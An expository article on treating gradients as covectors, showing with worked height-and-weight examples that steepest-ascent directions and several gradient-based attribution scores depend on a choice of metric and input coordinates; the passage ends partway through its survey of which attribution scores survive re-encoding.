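# Gradients as Covectors and the Metric Dependence of Gradient-Based Attributions

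## What are vectors, covectors and gradients, and what is an attribution?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a class label or a probability for each possible next word. It uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why a particular input led to a particular output. Attribution methods try to explain one prediction at a time. An attribution is a score for how much an input feature, or a component inside the network, contributed to an output. Many of these methods start from the derivative of the output with respect to the input, because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, can also compute this one with little extra computation.

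Backpropagation returns the derivative as a list of numbers, one for each feature. This list describes a covector, which is a different kind of object from an arrow, and turning it into an arrow requires a metric. People usually call the list the gradient and treat it as an arrow when they compare the sizes of its entries or move the input along it. Often nobody chooses the metric deliberately, and the units and coordinates of the data determine it. Different units or coordinates can reverse a ranking of features without changing any prediction.

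### Points, displacements and derivatives

An input to a network is a list of n numbers, so it is a point in an n-dimensional space. ResNet-50, an image classifier, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each picture is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. This list is the layer's activation for that input and is also a point in a space, usually one of a different dimension.

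The difference between two points is a displacement, and "vector" in the strict sense means a displacement. A small made-up model will serve as the example. It has two inputs, a person's height h in metres and weight w in kilograms, and its output is

f = 2h + 0.05w.

The displacement from a reference person of 1.70 m and 70 kg to a person of 1.80 m and 80 kg is v = (0.1, 10), and the output rises from 6.9 to 7.6.

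The derivative of f at a point is a linear function that takes a small displacement and returns the resulting change in output, to first order:

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ.

A covector is a linear function from displacements to numbers. The covector here has components g₁ to gₙ, the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, which together form the gradient array. The right-hand side applies the covector to the displacement v, an operation called a pairing and written g·v or gᵀv. In the example, g = (2, 0.05) and the pairing is 2 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7. The approximation is exact here because the model is linear.

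### What a change of coordinates does

Ranking the features by the size of their gradient entries puts height first, since 2 is forty times 0.05. If we record height in centimetres instead, the model becomes f = 0.02h + 0.05w. Each person's score stays the same, but the gradient is now (0.02, 0.05), so weight comes first.

The general rule covers any invertible matrix A that gives the inputs new coordinates x' = Ax. This is an input re-encoding: the data are the same, and the developer adjusts the model so that its predictions stay the same, with f_new(x') = f(A^(-1)x'). Two points x and y become Ax and Ay, and their difference becomes Ay − Ax = A(y − x). A displacement therefore transforms as

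v' = Av.

Moving the origin, as in x' = Ax + t, makes no difference, because t cancels in the subtraction. For the gradient, the chain rule applied to f(A^(-1)x') gives

g' = A^(-T)g,

where A^(-T) is the transpose of the inverse of A. The two laws pull in opposite directions, and in the pairing they cancel:

g'ᵀv' = (A^(-T)g)ᵀ(Av) = gᵀA^(-1)Av = gᵀv.

For the switch to centimetres, A multiplies the first entry of a displacement by 100 and leaves the second unchanged, so the first entry of the gradient is divided by 100.

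| | Height in metres | Height in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient array g | (2, 0.05) | (0.02, 0.05) |
| Displacement v | (0.1, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Products gᵢvᵢ | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Pairing g·v | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The extra height contributes 0.2 and the extra weight contributes 0.5 in either unit.

Re-encodings can also mix features. Suppose a clinic replaces weight by "excess weight" e = w − 20h. Substituting w = e + 20h gives f = 3h + 0.05e, so the entry for height rises from 2 to 3 although height is still in metres. The entry changes because the partial derivative with respect to height now holds e fixed instead of w. The displacement becomes (0.1, 8) and the pairing is still 0.7, but height now contributes 0.3 and excess weight 0.4. A change of coordinates never changes the total, but it can change how the total is split between features.

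Nonlinear changes of coordinates follow the same rules at each point, with the Jacobian in place of A. The Jacobian of a map from one list of numbers to another is the matrix J of its partial derivatives, with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂x'ᵢ/∂xⱼ. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives these rules for a network's weights. A vector v becomes Jv, and a covector g becomes J^(-T)g, which is the chain rule. The same rules apply to inputs. If the clinic stores the natural logarithm of weight, the gradient entry for weight at 80 kg becomes 0.05 × 80 = 4, and weight ranks above height even with height in metres. Each layer of a network also has a Jacobian, which maps a displacement of the layer's input to a displacement of its output. Backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of this Jacobian to carry a covector from the output back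 to the input.

### Why code hides the difference

A program stores both displacements and gradients as arrays of n numbers, so it raises no error when someone adds a gradient to an input or takes the cosine of the angle between a gradient and a displacement. The difference between them appears only when the coordinates change. If the first coordinate changes from metres to centimetres, a displacement of (2, 0.05) becomes (200, 0.05), whereas a gradient of (2, 0.05) becomes (0.02, 0.05). Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace a good deal of confusion in work on language models to this shared format, because it lets researchers compare or combine arrays that transform in opposite ways.

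Coordinates can also change inside a network. If we multiply one hidden unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but the gradient with respect to that unit becomes ten times smaller. This is called a function-preserving reparameterization. The gradient with respect to the network's input does not change, because the function from input to output is the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) therefore excludes input-side attributions and focuses on gradients with respect to a model's internal factors. It argues that these gradients remain correct derivatives in every coordinate system, but that their raw magnitudes do not establish which components matter to the function.

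### Scores built from the gradient

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input against which the method measures change. For a network F, an input x and a baseline b, the attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The paper gives a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. Some scores called attributions, including the oldest of the common ones, don't use a baseline.

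A **saliency map** scores feature i by the absolute value of the derivative, |∂F/∂xᵢ|. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced this score for image classifiers, taking the largest value over the colour channels at each pixel. The paper motivates it with a linear score, where it considers it easy to see that the magnitude of a pixel's coefficient "defines the importance" of the pixel. For a linear score of height and weight, the same reasoning gives one answer if height is in metres and another if it is in centimetres. This problem is easy to miss with pixels because they normally share a brightness scale. The maps do carry information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with no training data on object positions, and had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for a winner that had such data.

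**Gradient times input.** The score is xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The scores are the separate terms in the pairing of the gradient with the displacement from zero to x. Zero is thus an implicit baseline, and not always a sensible one. For the person of 1.80 m and 80 kg, the scores are 3.6 and 4.0, measured from a person with no height and no weight. With the reference person as baseline, (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ gives the 0.2 and 0.5 in the table. For text models, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) explains that the usual practice is to take the dot product of the gradient with a word's whole embedding, which gives one number per word.

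**Integrated gradients.** A single derivative can miss a contribution altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both a saliency map and gradient times input give x no credit, although moving from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Their remedy averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

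IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

In the example the average derivative is 1/2 and the displacement is 2, so the score is 1. In general the scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral from the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line.

The saliency map and the other two scores would measure different things even if units never changed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call a score local when it describes the effect of a tiny change around the input, and global when it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. They give the example of a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for an investor with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The local scores are 1.05 and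 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. The global scores are 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital came from the first. Both rankings make sense here, but the local one does so because both inputs are in dollars, which makes a one-dollar step the same size in either. Height and weight have no common unit, so comparing the output's sensitivity to them requires first choosing how many kilograms count as much as a metre.

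Terminology in this area can be misleading. *The elephant in the interpretability room* reserves "saliency" for gradient times input and integrated gradients and uses "sensitivity" for what plain gradients measure, so by that usage a saliency map made from plain gradients measures sensitivity.

### Probabilities, divergences and probes

Classifiers and language models end in a softmax, which converts a list of scores z₁, …, z_k, one for each class or word, into probabilities:

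pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k)).

The softmax output is this list of probabilities. Some displacements of the scores don't change it. For example, adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The choice of which quantity to differentiate also matters. Simonyan and colleagues used a class's raw score, rather than its probability, to generate images that typify the class, because an optimiser can raise the probability just by lowering the other scores.

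To compare two probability distributions P and Q, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, if P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), then KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. The formula contains only probabilities, so re-encoding the inputs or activations does not change its value if the model is adjusted to match.

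A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it the form softmax(Wa + c), where a is the activation and the probe learns W and c. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. On ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. A low error shows that a linear function can recover the property the probe predicts from that layer, but not that the network uses that property. In a small digit classifier with random, untrained weights, probes on the hidden layers cut the error from 8% to 2%.

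For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a word is masculine or feminine, the probe reduces to one array β and an offset c, and the log-odds of "yes" are β·a + c. The array β maps a displacement of the activation to a change in log-odds, so it is a covector and transforms like a gradient. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a displacement to its activations. One common method subtracts the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, which gives a displacement. Another adds β. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a type mismatch, valid only if the space of activations has Euclidean geometry, the geometry of ordinary distances and right angles.

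### What a metric is

A metric is a rule that gives displacements lengths and angles. In coordinates it is a symmetric matrix G, and the squared length of a displacement v is vᵀGv. G must be positive definite, so every nonzero displacement has positive length. Two nonzero displacements u and v are at right angles when uᵀGv = 0. For height and weight, a diagonal G sets how many kilograms have the same length as one metre.

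Using the Euclidean metric, G = I, is a choice that depends on the units, though it may not look like one. In metres and kilograms, it makes a step of one metre as long as a step of one kilogram, and the displacement from the reference person has length 10.0. In centimetres and kilograms, the identity matrix makes one centimetre as long as one kilogram, and the same displacement has length 14.1. The identity matrix therefore represents a different metric in each set of units. To keep the first metric when the units change, we transform its matrix by G' = A^(-T)GA^(-1), which gives a diagonal matrix with entries 0.0001 and 1 and keeps the length at 10.0.

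Standardising the data still leaves a choice of metric. In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020) discuss the same problem in neuroscientific theories of learning. They point out that dividing each variable by its mean or maximum removes the units but introduces an arbitrary normalising constant.

A metric also turns covectors into vectors, by sending g to G^(-1)g, and every "direction of steepest increase" depends on this step. The conversion needs a metric or some similar ingredient. If all coordinates double, the components of a displacement double and those of a covector halve, so copying the entries of a gradient array into a displacement gives different displacements before and after the change. Yao and colleagues prove more generally that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns covectors into vectors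 consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates is the one that sends every covector to zero. When G = I, the array G^(-1)g has the same entries as g, so, as Kristiadi and colleagues observe, it is easy to leave the metric out of the notation and then overlook it when the coordinates change.

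## Why does a direction of steepest increase require a metric?

A gradient array q gives the rate of change q·v along any displacement v. Doubling v doubles q·v, so q·v has no maximum over all displacements. To find the direction of steepest increase, we have to compare displacements of equal length, and a metric with matrix G defines length. The direction therefore depends on both q and G.

### Steepest ascent and the cheapest displacement

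Fix a squared length c and look for the displacement of that length that raises the output most:

maximise q·v subject to vᵀGv = c.

By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the derivative of q·v − λ(vᵀGv − c) with respect to v is zero at the maximum, for some number λ. This gives q = 2λGv, so v is a multiple of G^(-1)q. The constraint fixes the multiple:

v = √(c / qᵀG^(-1)q) · G^(-1)q.

The output rises by √(c · qᵀG^(-1)q), which is more than any other displacement of the same length achieves. The pairing q·v equals (G^(-1)q)ᵀGv, the inner product of G^(-1)q and v under G. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that value only when v points along G^(-1)q.

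Someone who wants to change a prediction often starts from the opposite end, with a target r for the rise in output, and looks for the smallest displacement that reaches it:

minimise vᵀGv subject to q·v = r.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2Gv = μq for some number μ, so v is again a multiple of G^(-1)q. This time the target fixes the multiple:

v = r G^(-1)q / (qᵀG^(-1)q).

Under the metric G, vᵀGv is the squared length of v. This is the shortest displacement that achieves the target, and its squared length is r² / (qᵀG^(-1)q). The solutions to the two problems point in the same direction.

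Textbooks often draw steepest ascent as the path perpendicular to a function's contour lines. Whether a path is perpendicular to them depends on the metric, although the contour lines do not. A small displacement u stays on a contour line if q·u = 0. The displacement G^(-1)q is then perpendicular to u under G, since (G^(-1)q)ᵀGu = q·u = 0, but it usually is not under another metric.

### What adding the raw gradient does

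A program that adds a multiple of the gradient array to an input uses G = I in whatever coordinates the data have. The model of height and weight, f = 2h + 0.05w, shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. Suppose we want to raise its output by 0.7 with the shortest possible step, taking G = I in each of three coordinate systems from the earlier example. The last one replaces weight with excess weight, e = w − 20h.

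| Coordinates in which G = I | Gradient array | Change in height | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height in metres, weight in kilograms | (2, 0.05) | 35.0 cm | 0.01 kg |
| Height in centimetres, weight in kilograms | (0.02, 0.05) | 4.8 cm | 12.1 kg |
| Height in metres, excess weight in kilograms | (3, 0.05) | 23.3 cm | 4.7 kg |

All three displacements raise the output by exactly 0.7, and each is the steepest in its own coordinates. With metres and kilograms, nearly the whole change is in height, while with centimetres and kilograms, most of the rise comes from weight. These two directions are 88 degrees apart on a graph where one metre is drawn as long as one kilogram, but 68 degrees apart where one centimetre is as long as one kilogram, because angles depend on the metric too.

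The general formula takes one line. In coordinates x' = Ax the gradient array is A^(-T)q. Adding it to x' moves the input by A^(-T)q in the new coordinates, and we multiply by A^(-1) to express the same step in the old ones:

A^(-1)A^(-T)q = (AᵀA)^(-1)q.

So the raw gradient step in the new coordinates is the steepest step in the old ones under the metric G = AᵀA. For the switch to centimetres, AᵀA has 10,000 and 1 on its diagonal, so a change of one metre has the same length as a change of 100 kilograms. The switch to excess weight changes no units, but its AᵀA also has nonzero entries off the diagonal. Kristiadi and colleagues do this calculation for a network's weights. A developer who rewrites the weights in new coordinates and runs ordinary gradient descent implicitly replaces the identity metric with JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the change of coordinates.

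Conversely, every positive definite matrix G factors as AᵀA, so choosing a metric amounts to choosing the coordinates in which to add the raw gradient.

### Every displacement that raises the output is steepest in some metric

If the metric is free, "steepest" excludes very little. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove this for learning rules, and their construction applies to any gradient. Take a displacement v with q·v > 0, and choose n − 1 independent arrays uᵢ with uᵢ·v = 0. Then define

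G = qqᵀ / (q·v) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ.

Multiplying G by v removes every term in the sum and leaves Gv = q, so v = G^(-1)q. G is also positive definite. For any x, xᵀGx equals (q·x)²/(q·v) plus the squares of the uᵢ·x. If all the uᵢ·x are zero, x is a multiple of v, so q·x is zero only if x is zero.

The displacement (0.1, 10) from the earlier example is not the steepest in any of the three rows above, but it is the steepest under the diagonal metric with entries 20 and 0.005, where one metre is as long as about 63 kilograms. Even growing by 10 cm while losing 3 kg, which raises the output by only 0.05, is steepest under some metric with nonzero off-diagonal entries, but not under any diagonal metric.

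One might reply that some of these metrics are far-fetched, and that a reasonable metric should not distort lengths too much. Shoji and colleagues do calculate how mild the distortion can be. They measure it by the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of G, and find that the lowest possible value is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|),

where ψ is the ordinary angle between q and v. But this angle compares a gradient array with a displacement, so it depends on the coordinates. For the displacement (0.1, 10), the lowest condition number is about 3,270 with height in metres and 2.3 with height in centimetres. The same step therefore looks far-fetched in one unit and reasonable in the other. Without a metric or some reason to prefer certain coordinates, the gradient separates displacements that raise the output from those that lower it, and goes no further.

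### Norms that come from no inner product

Lengths can come from any norm, not only from a matrix G. A norm is a rule for lengths that scales with the displacement, gives every nonzero displacement a positive length and obeys the triangle inequality. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) derives the steepest direction for an arbitrary norm. The dual norm of q is the greatest value of q·v over displacements v of length at most 1, and the steepest displacements are those that attain it.

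Suppose the length of a displacement is the size of its largest coordinate. Each coordinate can then move anywhere between −1 and 1 without affecting the others. To raise q·v as much as possible, each moves by the full amount in the direction of its gradient entry, so

vᵢ = sign(qᵢ),

and the output rises by |q₁| + … + |qₙ|. If an entry is zero, that coordinate can take any value in the range, so the steepest direction is no longer unique. Optimisers that use this rule to train networks go by the name of sign gradient descent.

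A step that uses only the signs of the gradient entries still depends on the units. The array of signs is (1, 1) for both metres and centimetres, but the step is one metre and one kilogram in the first case, and one centimetre and one kilogram in the second. The signs themselves can change when a re-encoding mixes features. If the clinic stores a size index s = w + 50h instead of weight, the model becomes f = −0.5h + 0.05s, and the sign rule now lowers height.

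If length is instead the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the best step changes only the coordinate whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value. When several entries tie, any mixture of those coordinates does equally well. The top feature in a saliency map is also the one with the largest absolute gradient entry, so under this norm it is the feature that changes the output most per unit of movement.

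Muon, a recent optimiser, uses a norm of this general kind for weight matrices. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises an analysis by Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), which interprets Muon as steepest descent under the spectral norm. This norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the steepest downward step is −UVᵀ, which keeps the singular directions and makes all the nonzero singular values equal. The spectral norm does not come from an inner product on matrices, but it still uses two metrics, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, because it compares their Euclidean lengths.

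### Why no rule can do without a metric

All the rules so far bring in some measure of length. A cleverer rule might conceivably turn a gradient into a displacement with no such ingredient. It would be a function φ that takes the gradient array and returns the components of a displacement, and it would have to describe the same displacement in every coordinate system:

φ(A^(-T)q) = Aφ(q) for every q and every invertible A.

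In two or more dimensions the only such function is φ = 0, by the theorem of Yao and colleagues mentioned earlier.

For linear rules, a change of scale is enough to show this. Let A multiply every coordinate by 2. Each gradient entry halves, so the condition becomes φ(q/2) = 2φ(q). But linearity gives φ(q/2) = φ(q)/2, so φ(q) must be 0.

A nonlinear rule can pass this test. For example, φ(q) = q/(q·q), the shortest displacement for a target of r = 1 under G = I, doubles when q halves. The general proof therefore uses re-encodings that leave the gradient array unchanged, which form the stabiliser of q.

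Suppose the clinic switches to h' = 2h and w' = w − 40h. The model becomes f = 2h' + 0.05w', so the formula looks the same as before and the gradient array is still (2, 0.05). Any rule that takes only this array must return the same two numbers in both coordinate systems. If it returns (2, 0.05), the displacement is 2 metres and 0.05 kg when the numbers are in the old coordinates, but 1 metre and 40.05 kg when they are in the new ones.

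To avoid the contradiction, the rule would have to return a displacement whose components are the same in both systems. That requires 2h = h, so the displacement can change only weight. But another re-encoding, h' = h − 0.025w and w' = 2w, also leaves the formula and the gradient unchanged, and it requires 2w = w, so the displacement cannot change weight either. Only the zero displacement satisfies both requirements.

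The proof for n dimensions follows the same steps:

1. For any nonzero q, choose coordinates in which q = (1, 0, …, 0), so that q·v is simply v₁. Every invertible A that preserves the first coordinate of all displacements then leaves q unchanged, and the condition on φ becomes φ(q) = Aφ(q).
2. Write v for φ(q). Let A add the first coordinate to the second. Then v₂ + v₁ = v₂, so v₁ = 0.
3. Let A double every coordinate except the first. Then 2vᵢ = vᵢ for i = 2, …, n, so these coordinates are zero as well.
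4. For q = 0, doubling all coordinates gives φ(0) = 2φ(0), so φ(0) = 0.

The proof uses a second coordinate, and the result fails in one dimension. Yao and colleagues give the exception φ(q) = r/q, which is the displacement that raises the output by a constant r. The target alone determines how far to move when there is only one feature, but with two or more, infinitely many displacements reach the target, and choosing between them requires something other than the gradient.

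An inner product determines the direction of steepest increase, but if its matrix G stays fixed when the coordinates change, converting q to the displacement G^(-1)q gives consistent results only for some coordinate changes. Yao and colleagues show that the displacement is then unaffected by changes that preserve lengths, such as rotations when G = I. Uniform rescaling changes the displacement's size but not its direction, so a researcher who tunes the step size by trial and error may never notice it. Stretching one coordinate relative to another still changes the direction.

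### From training networks to theories of the brain

In machine learning, this idea comes mainly from Shun-ichi Amari's work on training. *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) argues that when a network's weight space has a geometric structure, the ordinary gradient does not give the steepest direction. Amari's earlier conference paper, *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, derives the steepest-descent result for steps of fixed length. It calls the derivative of the loss a covariant vector and the change of weights a contravariant vector, which are older names for a covector and a vector, and converts the first into the second with G^(-1). Amari also recalls his 1967 result that learning works with any positive definite matrix in place of G^(-1), so the later papers had to justify choosing a particular one.

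For networks that define probability distributions, Amari chose the Fisher metric, which measures a small change of weights by how much it changes the distribution. He proved that in online learning, where the learner uses each example only once, natural gradient descent with a step size that shrinks as 1/t eventually estimates the weights as accurately as the best method that can use all the examples at once. This is a statistical benefit of the Fisher metric and does not follow from coordinate independence.

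For another problem, blind source separation, Amari derived the metric from a symmetry. A program recovers independent signals, such as the voices of several speakers, from recordings that mix them. Its adjustable weights form an invertible matrix W, and Amari required the metric to stay the same when any invertible matrix multiplies W from the right. For a loss with derivative D, the resulting gradient is DWᵀW, which he also called a natural gradient.

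Neurophysiology inspired the early learning algorithms for artificial neurons, as Ay recounts in *From the Euclidean to the Natural*, an introduction to a reprint of Amari's 1998 paper. Neuroscientists have since used gradient descent as a hypothesis about how brains change. They postulate a cost function, such as energy use or the mismatch between two distributions, and predict that synapses or neurons follow its gradient. Surace and colleagues object that a cost function alone does not predict a path, because the path also depends on the metric. In most such theories, neuroscientists choose the Euclidean metric by accident when they write down partial derivatives in the parameters at hand.

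Their simplest example has a single parameter x and the cost (x − 1)². If x starts at 2 and moves at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the cost, it falls to 1.61 after a quarter of a unit of time. If the parameter is instead s = √x, and s moves at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the cost with respect to s, x falls to 1.07 in the same time. With one parameter, this choice can change only the speed of descent, but with more parameters it can also change the path.

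Published theories have the same problem. In a 2007 model that used the Euclidean metric, a neuron adjusted the slope and offset of its response curve to bring its activity distribution close to exponential. A 2013 model kept the cost function but used the Fisher metric, and predicted different dynamics. Surace and colleagues compare the same two metrics in a theory of how synapses change the size of each signal and the probability of releasing one, and again get different paths. They add that a metric could instead reflect metabolic energy use, since raising a release probability from 0.9 to 1.0 may take more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. The experimental data agree with the Euclidean metric in this case, but Surace and colleagues doubt that there are enough data to rule out a metabolic one.

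The construction by Shoji and colleagues strengthens the objection. If a theorist can choose the metric after seeing the data, and can vary it from point to point, then "the brain follows the gradient of this cost" predicts little more than that the cost falls. The hypothesis predicts more if the theorist commits to a metric beforehand. Surace and colleagues suggest some principles for choosing one. Changes with equal metabolic costs could be assigned equal lengths, or the metric could treat neurons of the same type equally. Weber's law, which treats changes of the same relative size as equivalent, would suggest a constant metric on a logarithmic scale. Surace and colleagues see no clear reason why natural selection should favour the Fisher metric, whatever its standing in statistics.

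### Coordinate independence does not select the Fisher metric

It would be easy to conclude that the Euclidean metric is at fault and that a more sophisticated one would cure the dependence on coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues show that this is a mistake. Any metric gives coordinate-independent results if its matrix changes along with the coordinates, by the rule G' = A^(-T)GA^(-1):

(G')^(-1)q' = (AG^(-1)Aᵀ)(A^(-T)q) = A(G^(-1)q).

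The right-hand side is the original displacement in the new coordinates. If we convert the Euclidean metric for metres and kilograms to centimetres in this way, the steepest direction becomes (200, 0.05), which is still 2 metres and 0.05 kg. The rows of the earlier table disagreed because each used a different metric. This is consistent with the theorem of Yao and colleagues, because the rule now takes both q and G as inputs.

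The formula is exact for a step of any size if the change of coordinates is linear. If the change is nonlinear, the formula is exact only for infinitesimal steps and approximate for larger ones. For instance, if the clinic stores the logarithm of weight, the formula converts a step of 12.1 kg from 70 kg into an increase of 0.172 in the logarithm, which raises the person's weight by 13.2 kg.

The Fisher metric is still convenient in practice, because a program that recomputes it from the model in new coordinates gets the correctly transformed matrix automatically, whereas someone has to transform the Euclidean metric by hand. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a large family of other matrices built from the network's Jacobian has the same property, and that common approximations to the Fisher metric lose it for many changes of coordinates. They conclude that the case for the Fisher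 metric has to rest on more distinctive properties than invariance, such as the statistical efficiency that Amari proved.

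## Which attribution scores survive a change of input coordinates?

The direction of steepest increase depends on a metric because finding it means turning a covector into a displacement. Many attribution scores avoid this conversion by pairing the gradient with a given displacement, such as the difference between an input and a baseline. The pairing has the same value in all coordinates. Instead of a metric, these scores need a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, or a set of axes along which to split the total. Any of these can change when someone re-encodes the inputs.

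### Same function, different weights

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They require an attribution method to give two such networks identical scores, and call this implementation invariance. Gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function a network computes, so both they and integrated gradients meet the requirement.

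Some methods that pass scores back layer by layer give scores that depend on how the network computes the function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of Deep SHAP, which splits credit at each layer in turn. Take f = x₁x₂x₃, which is symmetric in its three features, and let every feature go from 0 to 1. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₃, Deep SHAP gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes the same function by multiplying x₂ by x₃ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

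Implementation invariance does not cover input re-encoding. It compares networks that return the same output for every input array. When the clinic switches from metres to centimetres, the new model returns a different output for the array (1.8, 80), so implementation invariance does not require the two models to have the same attributions. A saliency map satisfies implementation invariance but still changes with the units.

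### Four re-encodings

The changes of coordinates in the earlier examples fall into four types:

- **Translation**, x' = x + t, such as a switch from Celsius to kelvin.
- **Per-feature scaling**, x'ᵢ = dᵢxᵢ with dᵢ > 0, such as a switch from metres to centimetres.
- **Invertible mixing**, x' = Ax, such as replacing weight by excess weight.
- **Nonlinear per-feature change**, x'ᵢ = φᵢ(xᵢ) with φᵢ smooth and increasing, such as storing the logarithm of weight.

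A score survives if each feature keeps the same number after the developer adjusts the model and converts any baseline. Mixing creates new features, so the table also records whether the sum of the scores survives mixing.

| Score | Translation | Scaling | Mixing | Nonlinear change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient entries, ranked by size | Yes | No | No | No | Metric and axes |
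| Norm of the gradient | Yes | No | Only if A preserves lengths | No | Metric |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No | No | Metric, axes and a noise distribution |
| Directional derivative g·v | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the Jacobian converts v | Displacement |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | Sum only | No | Zero point and axes |
| Gradient times (input − baseline) | Yes | Yes | Sum only | No | Baseline and axes |
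| Attribution patching, summed over a component | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Two inputs |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Sum only | Sum only | Baseline, path and axes |
| Baseline Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Sum only | Yes | Baseline and axes |

### Gradients, norms and added noise

A translation has A = I, so the rule g' = A^(-T)g does not change the gradient array. Scaling divides entry i by dᵢ, and a nonlinear per-feature change divides it by the slope φᵢ'(xᵢ). Both preserve the sign of each entry and keep zero entries at zero, but they can change the order of the entries by size.

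Mixing input coordinates can change how a saliency map ranks the pixels of an image, even though the pixels share a brightness scale. Suppose the gradient for the red, green and blue values is (1, 1, 1) at pixel A and (2, 0, 0) at pixel B. The largest entry is 1 at A and 2 at B, so a map that takes the maximum over the channels ranks B first. Now store each pixel as its average brightness Y = (R + G + B)/3 and two colour differences, R − Y and B − Y. The gradients become (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0), so the map ranks A first. Ranking by the Euclidean norm of the gradient also reverses, because the norms at A and B change from 1.7 and 2 to 3 and 2.8.

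SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input, to produce a cleaner map:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with covariance σ²I.

SmoothGrad's noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same spread in every direction, and comparing spreads in different directions requires a metric. For example, let f = h²w for a person 1.80 m tall. The raw gradient's weight component is h² = 3.24 per kilogram, whether the model takes height in metres or centimetres. With σ = 1 and height in metres, the noise in height has a standard deviation of one metre, and SmoothGrad's score for weight is h² + 1 = 4.24. With height in centimetres, the standard deviation is one centimetre and the score is 3.2401. SmoothGrad's score for weight therefore depends on the unit for height.

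*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) treats the noise scale as a hyperparameter of the explanation, so the user has to choose it. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes how the noise affects the function. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation, like a high-pass filter, and the noise damps it, like a low-pass filter. For isotropic normal noise, the damping factor for a wave with frequency array ω is exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2). The phase of the wave at x is the pairing ω·x, so ω is a covector, and its length ‖ω‖ depends on the metric. With a general noise covariance Σ, the factor is exp(−ωᵀΣω/2), so Σ acts as an inverse metric. If the user converts Σ to AΣAᵀ along with the inputs, the averaged gradient transforms like any other covector.

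### Pairing the gradient with a difference

A directional derivative g·v is the rate of change along a given displacement v. It stays the same under all four re-encodings, provided that v is small and is converted with the Jacobian. The user has to supply v, and a score for one direction, such as "the direction towards this other image", is narrower in scope than a ranking of all pixels.

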